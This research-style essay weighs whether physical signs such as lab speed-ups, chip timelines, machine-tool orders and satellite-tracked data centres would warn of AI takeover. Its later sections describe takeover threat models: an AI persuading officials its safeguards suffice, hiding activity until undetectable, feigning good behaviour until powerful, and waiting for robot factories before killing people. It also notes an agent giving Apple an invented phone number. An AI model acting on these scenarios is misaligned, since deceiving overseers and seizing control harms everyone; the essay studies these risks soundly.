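| Machine-tool and component orders | Value and type of orders | Trade associations and listed suppliers | Six to eighteen months | Recovery from a recession |
| Permits and grid requests | Floor space, generators, megawatts | Local governments and grid operators | One to three years | Speculative applications |
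| Construction | Dates of land clearing, roofs and equipment | Satellite companies and research groups | Six months to three and a half years | A plant that stays mostly idle |
| First output | Units made or shipped | Manufacturers and market researchers | Almost none | Sales for display or research |

### Autonomous laboratories

Shorter design and laboratory cycles would probably come first. In autonomous laboratories like the A-Lab, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that compared such software with other ways of choosing experiments. Their main measure is the acceleration factor,

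experiments the comparison method needs ÷ experiments the software needs

to reach the same result. The median was 6, and the range ran from 1.3 to 100.

A factor of 6 counts experiments and leaves out the days spent preparing samples or repairing robots, so it doesn't mean that research took a sixth of the time. Most of the studies also compared the software with random choice, which an experienced chemist could easily beat. Only 7 of the 33 factors in the review came from new physical experiments with both methods, and most of the rest came from simulations on old data.

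Comparisons with human experts are rarer and less favorable to the software. In one simple task, finding the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 attempts and the software needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. Another study compared 50 chemists with the software on a reaction with many more variables. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

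Speed-ups measured in days or hours are more relevant to physical compression. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects several. One robotic system made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand, which is 1.7 times faster. Another ran 688 experiments in eight days. At an estimated half a day per experiment, a chemist would have taken 344 days, or about 40 times as long.

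Whole projects sped up much less. One protein-engineering project that combined AI with automated testing took six months, including shipping delays, instead of the usual 6 to 12, so it was at most twice as fast. The researchers thought better planning could reduce the total to two months, and a laboratory running continuously might need only one or two weeks.

Hebenstreit and colleagues conclude that current general-purpose AI could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They base this judgement on scattered reports, many from the systems' developers, that use different baselines. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that even future AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments.

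*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. To judge how much time this saved, we would need to know how long a skilled team takes to run the same tests and whether the laboratory found a useful catalyst any sooner.

Mechanical engineering matters more for robots and factories, but its public measurements mostly concern single parts. Adesiji and colleagues include a robotic system called BEAR, which searched for the toughest version of a small printed structure. BEAR found a tougher structure than a grid search of 600 designs, each tested three times, and used 18 times fewer experiments. With equal numbers of experiments, its best structure was only about 1.2 times as tough as the comparison method's. An engine or robot arm has many parts that must work together, so a saving on one part may not carry over to the whole machine.

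### One chip, three development times

Computer chips provide better evidence because outsiders can date more of the stages. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, and said they had taken it "from design to production in nine months" with help from OpenAI's own models.

The nine months cover only part of the project. According to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, they ran from the first detailed description of the circuits in code to tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said this used to take 18 months to two years. By his figures, this step was 2 to 2.7 times faster.

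Shan, Xie and Nanos (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026) counted about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to the chip's tape-out. In August 2026 OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start deploying it by the end of the year (Mathur, *'We made a chip and it is fast'*). If OpenAI keeps to that plan, the project will have taken about 30 months from first hires to first deployment.

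If the other stages would have taken just as long without AI, the project would have lasted 39 to 45 months at the old pace of 18 to 24 months for the design step. It took 30, which would make the whole project 1.3 to 1.5 times faster. AI probably doesn't deserve all the credit for that. Ho stressed the talent of his engineers, and Broadcom supplied experience that a new chip team would lack. According to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, OpenAI attributed the nine-month design step only partly to AI, which sped up specific aspects of the work.

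The public dates aren't quite consistent either. Ho spoke of starting "that work" in November 2025 and of the first chips coming online in May 2026, only six months later. According to Shan and colleagues, the team was finishing the design around November 2025. Ho may have meant a narrower task, but an analyst needs to know which date is right to measure the saving.

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, report a far larger saving at the company Verkor. They say their AI agent turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours, while a leading-edge chip usually takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. Dividing 18 months by 12 hours gives a speed-up of about 1,100 times, but that compares two very different chips. Verkor's processor would perform about as well as an old low-end laptop chip. It reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of its 1.6 gigahertz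 target, and exists only as a layout based on design rules meant for research. A fair comparison would time human engineers working from the same specification.

### Has the chip industry become faster?

If AI had already sped up chip development generally, industry surveys might begin to show it. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports on 604 people who work on verification, or checking that a chip does what its designers intended. Of these, 82.8% used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across the verification process. Respondents mostly used it to find the causes of errors and to write tests.

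Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that verification takes up roughly half of project time. By Amdahl's law, making all of it twice as fast would make a project only 1.33 times faster. The study also found that most projects were behind schedule, but they could still be taking less time than before if managers who expect AI to help are setting shorter deadlines.

The clearest bad news is how often chips fail on the first attempt. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects said the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022, though Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Each failure requires another round of manufacturing,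 which can use up months that AI saved in design.

Harry Foster, who leads the Siemens research, warns against blaming any single cause. Chips now combine more processors, software and safety functions, so there is more to check. AI may have helped engineers attempt harder chips in the same time, which would be a benefit but would not shorten the cycle.

### Prototypes, gears and machine tools

A prototype is better evidence than a drawing because it has to work. OpenAI and Broadcom had samples of Jalapeño running at their target speed in June 2026, about half a year before the planned deployment, but the wait between prototype and product can be much longer, as with ASML's 18 years for EUV. A single prototype is easy to overrate, since a company can assemble one by hand at any cost. A series of improved versions at ever shorter intervals would be more convincing.

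Component orders matter most when a part is scarce. For humanoids, that part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that reduces speed and increases turning force. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's reference design includes six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type limits humanoid output to about 500,000 a year, even if no other industry used any.

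The supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be the next limit, at about 1.25 million humanoids. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are so plentiful that a million humanoids would hardly affect their supply.

Before anyone could make several million humanoids a year, gear makers would have to expand, which would require new machines and trained workers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand for robots. Observers should see expansion on that scale in the order books of gear makers and their suppliers before they see it in robot sales.

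The limit of 500,000 could change without any such orders. A simpler robot would need fewer precision gears, and better software sometimes makes up for cheaper hardware. Robots with very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers needed. Propellers and possibly chips limit drone production instead.

Machine-tool orders cover a wider range of factories. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association publishes its members' orders every month, usually within two weeks, and an American association publishes similar figures. Delivery and installation take months, so a jump in orders should precede new output. But orders also rise and fall steeply with the economy. Japanese makers' orders grew by about 70% in 2021 as industry recovered from the pandemic. A similar jump would be much more informative if it came from manufacturers of robots and reducers while carmakers were ordering as usual.

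### Permits and requests for electricity

Big projects create paperwork before any construction is visible. In the United States, a data centre with backup diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit. The application lists the number and power of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Many local governments put these documents online. Factories also need building permits and electricity, so similar records could reveal a robot plant a year or more before it opened.

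Grid operators publish requests for new connections, but many of the projects will never be built. By late 2025, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 200 gigawatts, well over twice the highest demand the state had ever recorded. Developers often apply in several places for one project and build wherever they get power first. Signed contracts, deposits and equipment on site are therefore better evidence of what will be built than the volume of requests.

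### What satellites can show

Construction is the easiest stage for outsiders to follow, and AI data centres show how well they can follow it. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first for November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

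The ranking also looks ahead. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be the largest when it is complete in 2028, at about 2,263 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts get such figures. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the chips can use. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, and about 80% of those for computing power capacity fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

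Repeated satellite images also show when land is cleared, roofs are completed and equipment arrives. The sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so anyone who follows the images can expect at least a year's notice of a large new site.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are hard to find, and many small ones could add up to a lot of computing. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Analysts often can't tell which company uses a site. Plans can also change, as when Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. The database includes planned sites only after construction has started, so it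 rarely extends more than two or three years ahead.

Commercial trackers cover more. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model of 5,000 facilities that draws on property records, permits and power use, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026).

Robot factories would be harder to recognise than data centres. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units, rows of generators and substations because these distinguish a data centre from an ordinary warehouse or factory. From above, a plant that makes robots may look like one that makes washing machines. Conversions are even harder to see because most of the changes happen under an existing roof. Ford, for example, converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Ukraine's production of small piloted drones began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year, with no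 large factory to photograph.

A visible factory can also suggest more production than is taking place. Agility's RoboFab plant has a stated target of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently makes 150 to 500. An analyst who inferred output from floor space would overestimate it by a factor of at least 20.

### How robots could shorten the notice

The amount of warning from factory construction depends on where the factory is built. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant could take only 6 to 10 months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they expect companies to spend much of 2028 building capacity. For roughly a year, observers could see orders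 and building sites while humanoid output was still low.

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build factories and make components. They expect these robots to matter only after the first few waves of production. If so, the first factories would still be built at human speed, and later ones could be built faster.

Suppose analysts need two months to find a factory under construction and estimate its capacity. If construction takes nine months, they have seven months' notice before the factory opens, but if robots reduce construction to three months, they have only one. Building three times faster cuts the notice by a factor of seven because the analysts still need their two months. AI could speed up their work too, but they would still have to wait for clear satellite images and for local governments to publish permits.

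Component shortages would also get shorter. If robots could build and run new gear factories, a shortage of reducers might last months instead of years. Observers who based their timing on the first wave of expansion would then expect the next wave too late.

### Investment or compression?

Most of these signs show that someone is spending money. Suppose two countries each order thousands of machine tools and start building twenty robot factories. One relies on human engineers with an enormous budget, while the other uses AI that has halved the time its engineers need. For the first few months, the orders, permits and satellite images could look identical.

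The two countries would differ in how long each stage took. Outsiders can measure some of this from satellite images, which show when builders cleared the land and finished the roof. If comparable factories in the same country took ten months in the first wave and five in the third, construction would have become faster, but night shifts, prefabricated parts or waived permits could explain that as well as AI could.

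The design work leaves no trace on a building site, so outsiders would still need the company's records to find out whether AI shortened it.

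## Could a takeover become irreversible before the physical economy speeds up?

People can spot new factories months or years before they open by tracking machine orders and building sites. This warning helps them keep control of AI only if they still have control when construction starts. AI researchers have argued for years about whether they would.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

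Much of the argument concerns the speed of "takeoff", AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

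Christiano expects a slow takeoff because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The slightly worse AI would already be very useful, so companies would use it and output would rise. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* objects that AI might hardly affect total output until it was about to transform the economy. A reply that appears to be Christiano's considers the simplest case, in which total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as humans do. If it quadruples, the doubling begins when AI produces half as much as humans do. The table shows how fast total output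 would grow in the years before the doubling, assuming human output stays constant.

| Year before the first one-year doubling | Growth if AI output triples yearly | Growth if AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 2% | 0.6% |
| Third | 7% | 2% |
| Second | 20% | 9% |
| Last | 50% | 33% |

With ordinary human growth added, the tripling case just counts as slow and the quadrupling case as fast. But people would have only about a year less notice in the fast case, so the label matters less than it seems. The reply's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff was 40–50%, up from 30% earlier, with most of that probability close to the boundary between slow and fast.

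Regulation could also make the test misleading. As *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out, governments might keep strong AI out of housing and medicine. People could then live with it for years without output growing much faster. The definition also leaves out control, which people could lose before, between or after the two periods of growth it compares.

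### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that faster growth and the point of no return are separate effects of AI capabilities. Each effect needs its own set of capabilities and then some time to happen. He compares using economic growth to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

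Suppose the capabilities for faster growth arrive at time G and take g years to raise world output. The capabilities for a takeover arrive at time P and take p years to bring about the point of no return. The point of no return comes first if

P − G < g − p

If new products take four years to affect world output and a political takeover takes one, the point of no return would come first even if the capabilities for a takeover arrived up to three years after those for growth. These figures are invented, but Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect a long delay for growth. Companies would have to design and test new products, build factories, and compete with firms that had already paid for theirs. Wars can be quicker. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years.

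This is a strong argument against waiting for world output to rise, but a weaker one against relying on earlier physical signs. Suppose machine orders and building permits jumped one year after AI gained the capabilities for growth, and a takeover also took one year after AI gained the capabilities for that. Whether the signs came before the takeover would then depend on which capabilities arrived first.

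Economic uses of AI might come first because there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might also be able to do the tasks a takeover needs. The 30% is a reasonable guess. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 30% of all work for free and people moved to the remaining work, output would rise by about 43%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling today's rate.

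He thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return will come years before growth speeds up, but accepts that it could come at the same time or years later. He expects it to be a period in which people gradually lose influence, not a single day. He agrees that the stock-market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than world output, since investors can react before any product has spread.

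### How people could lose control first

An AI could gain political or military influence before it was cheap enough to change the economy. AI has to cost less than ordinary workers to replace them, but a single very capable AI's advice could be worth a million dollars a day to a political faction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Running around the clock at human speed, it would cost about $88 million a year, or 2,200 times what an American manual worker earns. The AI persuades the people in charge that its safeguards are good enough, and they soon pass the point of no return. Output grows only gradually afterwards, because the AI is expensive and still has restrictions to overcome. By Christiano's definition this is a slow takeoff, although people lose control before growth speeds up.

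An AI may only need to neutralise the people who would otherwise stop it, without running a government. If a safety method had failed, an AI could support the many respected people who already believed that the method worked. Humans could do something similar with less capable AI. For example, a company or government that dismissed the risk could use its AI to win the argument about it. None of this would require building anything, so there would be no sign of it in satellite images or order books.

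In 2020, Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. The opposition is harder to neutralise now that several American states and the European Union have laws on frontier AI.

In something like a cold war, the superpowers might also keep most of their best AI research off the market. World output could then stay on trend even though AI was good enough to raise it. Some signs would still be visible, because an army that used its AI to build weapons in large numbers would need factories.

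A fourth possibility is that research tools improve faster than the inventions they produce can spread. Suppose a new generation of tools arrives every six months, and each generation's inventions take four years to affect output. By the time the first generation's inventions affected output, eight more generations would have arrived. If the sixth generation caused a point of no return within a few months of arriving, people would lose control before growth sped up.

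Kokotajlo adds other routes, including AI persuasion that ruins public debate and new weapons that make a global catastrophe easier to cause. He argues that so many routes make it more likely that at least one will happen before growth speeds up. That is true, but the routes are not independent, because several depend on powerful people trusting an AI, or its owners, without good reason. A society careful enough to avoid one of these would probably avoid some of the others too.

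### Had Europe already won by 1700?

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and he thinks world growth really picked up only around 1850. In his view, it was already fairly clear by 1700 that Europeans would dominate, and other peoples could do little to change that.

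The date seems too early for much of Asia. In 1700 India and China produced roughly half of the world's output, and no European power ruled either. The Mughal Empire had defeated the English East India Company in a war that ended in 1690. The company took control of Bengal only after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and Britain first defeated China in 1842. Hindsight makes it easy to think that these outcomes were settled in 1700.

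But a later date would not make world output a better warning. Britain controlled most of India by 1850, when world growth was only starting to pick up.

World growth had also risen somewhat before 1700. In one reconstruction, output grew by 0.10% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.27% a year from 1500 to 1700. But such estimates are partly guesswork, and the rise would have been hard to recognise at the time. World output grew by about 0.25% a year from 1350 to 1500, as Europe recovered from the Black Death, and someone looking back from 1650 would have found that growth since 1500 was slightly slower than that. Figures for a leading country would have been more informative, since Britain's population grew nearly three times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the five centuries before.

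European conquest also depended on ships, guns and forts, which everyone nearby could see. The example therefore shows that power can shift without showing up in world output, but not that it can shift without physical signs.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison. Other cases may fit better, and it's unclear what in colonial history would correspond to an AI with goals its developers didn't intend. He claims only that losing control before growth speeds up would not be totally inconsistent with history, which seems right.

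### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected to see

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff in a long online chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year, and then an AI kills everyone within seconds. He thinks such an AI could bypass the ordinary economy by building nanotechnology.

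Yudkowsky argues that a slightly worse AI could have much less effect. Chimpanzees have brains very like ours, he says, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, two nuclear reactors with almost identical designs can behave very differently. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing.

He adds that an AI's incentives can also change suddenly. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity would have reason to wait until it could hide all of it, because its operators would probably notice the other 5%. If so, people could learn little about the danger from the absence of smaller attempts. But this argument concerns what an AI chooses to do, and Christiano's case for visible growth rests mainly on companies using AI to make money.

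Yudkowsky also expects little growth because of regulation. He argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time goes to getting permission to sell it. In his example, a company whose AI was about to end the world might be able to use it to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would approve the car a few years too late. Christiano answers that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines, and that he would be surprised if every country refused to build them. Christiano has the better case here, because robots and machine tools don't need years of trials the way medicines do.

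Christiano also described what he expected to see before the most dramatic changes:

- hundreds of billions of dollars spent by a company like Google on automating AI research
- trillions of dollars of investment in AI and its hardware
- a massive expansion of chip manufacturing that drives up the price of its inputs

He did not expect steel production to rise at that point, because the new capacity would go into computers. Someone relying on his forecast would therefore watch chip factories and data centres rather than heavy industry as a whole.

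The gigawatt data centres now under construction fit this forecast better than Yudkowsky's, since he doubted that AI could earn enough under existing rules to attract such investment. But they provide little evidence about whether growth or loss of control comes first. Yudkowsky allowed that people might invest a trillion dollars in AI while the dangerous system came from a small, separate project, and he compared this to the Wright brothers, who did only a tiny part of all the research on travelling machines.

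Sales of AI coding tools provide another partial test. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would soon reach a value of less than $10 million a year, which would then double every year. At that pace, the figure would have been less than about $160 million by 2025, but Anthropic reported that its coding tool alone had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2025. Useful AI earned a lot of money before any takeover, as Christiano expected, but sales rose much faster than he guessed. This evidence covers only software, which can spread without new factories.

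Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet, partly because Yudkowsky could win some of the proposed bets only when the world ended. Christiano, the main defender of the view that economic change would be visible first, thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, but he added that this "might be too late to be helpful".

### Would an AI need its own factories?

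The strongest reason to expect physical change before a takeover becomes irreversible is that AI systems depend on people to make their chips and supply their electricity. If an AI killed its human workers, the power stations would soon fail unless robots could run and repair them. The AI would also need mines, chip factories and transport to replace its hardware. Building all this would take years, and much of the construction would be visible.

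Nanotechnology might remove the need for that construction. An AI that did not care about its own survival could also attack earlier, and Kokotajlo mentions that some AI systems might want a catastrophe. In most other cases, an AI would have good reason to wait for an economy that could run without people.

Davidson and Hadshar think many routes to takeover involve new infrastructure, but they expect the industrial explosion to follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. They expect intellectual work to be easier to automate than physical work for three reasons. The intellectual tasks that matter most, such as AI research, cover a narrower range, people leave more records of how they do them, including documents and meeting notes, and the work is entirely virtual, which avoids many practical difficulties.

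AI has also been improving faster than robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these trends mean that what AI can do with a dollar of computing would double about every eight months. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency.

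If they are right, AI will for a time be better than people at most intellectual work while people still do most physical work. Operating the machines would not guarantee that people stay in control during this period. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Cortés conquered Mexico with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and the East India Company ruled India with a mostly Indian army. An AI could likewise rely on human workers who followed its instructions because it paid them well or because their managers trusted it.

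People could lose control while an AI still depends on them, but that dependence would make the loss easier to reverse. As long as people run the power stations, they can switch off the data centres if enough of them see the danger and agree to act. Kokotajlo's point of no return could still come before an AI can do without people, because he defines it by people's ability to reduce the risk, and they may lose that ability if they can't persuade enough others to act.

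Davidson and Hadshar also give a reason to doubt the sudden ending Yudkowsky describes. Some technologies may not improve much faster until industry has built more equipment for experiments. Nanotechnology could be one of them, and laboratories and factories would then have to expand visibly first. They do not rule out that AI might quickly develop advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion.

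Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI has little power until people give it access to money, machines or important decisions. They say it must first perform well in less important settings, where people can find and correct its faults.

This is a good reason to expect people to discover many kinds of failure early, but it is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Doctors' early, informal use of ChatGPT also shows that people don't always wait for an institution to decide. And when a developer uses its best model internally, hardly anyone outside the company has a say.

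### The order of events in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 ending where the AI wins, a whistleblower reveals evidence in October 2027 that a company's best AI is misaligned, but an oversight committee votes to keep using it. People probably lose their last chance of control that December, before the robot build-out of 2028. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years later.

The scenario supports each side of the dispute on a different point. The AI waits for a robot economy before it attacks, as the argument about physical dependence predicts. But it already has the government's trust by then, and the government helps create the special economic zones where it builds the robots. People can see the factories and mostly welcome them.

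A boom in robots would not show people which ending they were in, because robots also become common by 2029 in the ending where researchers switch to a safer AI that people can oversee. The most useful evidence in the story comes from the whistleblower. It does not concern factories and is available months before the build-out, but the committee decides to go ahead despite having it.

Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario, so although it shows in detail how his 2020 argument could play out, it isn't independent evidence that the argument is correct.

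### What physical evidence is worth in each order

The value of physical evidence depends on which of these orders turns out to be right.

| Order | When it would happen | Value of physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth speeds up years before people could lose control | Weaker AI spreads widely, as Christiano expects | High. Even official statistics could arrive in time. |
| Factories come first, and people could lose control while total output is still near its trend | A takeover needs new infrastructure, but not much of it | High for orders, permits and satellite images, low for national accounts |
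| People lose control first, and factories follow | AI wins trust or neutralises its opponents, as in AI 2027 | Low as a warning. Data centres show where computing power is growing, but not who controls it. |
| People lose control and growth never visibly speeds up beforehand | Governments hoard the technology, or the AI is too expensive for ordinary work | Misleading. Normal growth would look reassuring. |
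| Everything changes almost at once | AI quickly develops nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky expects | Almost none |
| Growth speeds up and people keep control | People limit what AI may do, or researchers make it safe | High as evidence of physical compression, but a false alarm about takeover |

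## What can be concluded and decided while physical evidence is missing?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows whether new factories or a loss of control would come first. So far they can see little physical compression. How much they should conclude from that depends on how likely they would be to see more by now if it were coming.

### What a quiet year implies

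Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance to fast compression, in which AI greatly speeds up industry within about a decade, and a 70% chance to slow diffusion. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Even if fast compression is coming, the analyst sees a 90% chance that nothing will show this year, because the growth is still small and the results are still unpublished. Under slow diffusion, that chance is 99%. If the year passes without any visible change, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for fast compression of

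(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.28

The year without visible change has lowered the analyst's probability of fast compression from 30% to 28%. A visible change would have raised it to 81%, because such a change is ten times as likely under fast compression as otherwise.

A lack of evidence becomes informative once fast compression would almost certainly have produced some. Orders for machine tools and precision gears are a good place to look for it. Suppose the analyst starts with a 30% probability of fast compression, and thinks orders in a given year would have only a 20% chance of looking normal under fast compression but a 95% chance under slow diffusion. Normal orders that year would then lower the probability of fast compression to about 8%.

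Years without physical signs also accumulate as evidence against fast compression if the signs should be getting stronger. If fast compression were happening, the chance of seeing nothing might be 90% in the first year, 70% in the second and 40% in the third, compared with 99% each year under slow diffusion. Three years without signs would then lower the probability of fast compression from 30% to 10%.

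People who believe in fast compression can explain away each of these results. They can say that the factories are secret, that orders look normal because growth started from a small base, and that papers are missing because journals are slow. Each explanation is sometimes right. But if believers always find an explanation after the evidence fails to appear, nobody can test their theory. They can avoid this by naming in advance a sign and the date by which it should appear, as AI 2027 does with its forecast of a million new robots a month by the end of 2028.

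### Forecasters who looked for a deciding question

The disagreement would matter less if some observation in the next few years could settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt, made in April and May 2023, to find one. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and all eleven concerned participants were experts in relevant fields.

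The sceptics and the concerned participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explains only part of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

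Participants also proposed questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change minds. The best question for both groups was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

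Questions about near-term economic effects, though often discussed, were not strong either. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that we should partly expect a low number, because if the two groups knew of a question that could close most of the gap between them, they would already disagree less. The two groups were also waiting for different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI that sought power in harmful ways.

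Physical evidence might do somewhat better than these results suggest. Some of the sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, so they might take a self-expanding robot industry more seriously than a rise in office productivity. The sample was small, though, and the concerned participants came through referrals from the study's funder and effective altruists, so other experts might have found better questions.

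Much of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

### Two camps with the same forecast for 2029

The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams ran into the same problem. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, sets out what they agreed on.

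Both teams think AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. They think this probably won't happen before 2029, and they expect the world at the start of that year to look basically as it does now. They also think that by then AI may beat experts on most existing tests but still sometimes fail to book a flight.

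If two theories give an observation the same probability, the observation can't support one over the other. An ordinary-looking 2028 would therefore give us almost no evidence about which team is right.

The AI 2027 team agreed to this forecast only narrowly, and its members have pushed back their own dates for strong AGI. Between the scenario's release and the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and their co-author Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but if the dates keep moving later as they get closer, outsiders should trust the method behind them less.

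Both teams could also be wrong about the forecast they share. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts already make that doubtful, at least for a science that needs no laboratory.

### What CRUX has tested

The joint essay ended with a promise to develop measures that could distinguish between the two futures. Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped start CRUX, a group of 17 researchers with differing expectations about AI, and Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that CRUX gives AI agents a few long, messy tasks in the real world instead of hundreds of short test questions.

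In the first test, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple then took ten days to approve it. The agent's two notable mistakes were losing track of its login details and giving Apple an invented phone number. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on making and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

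Even in software, then, most of the time was spent waiting for someone else's approval. The researchers also used the test to warn Apple four weeks before they published, so that it could prepare for thousands of automated submissions.

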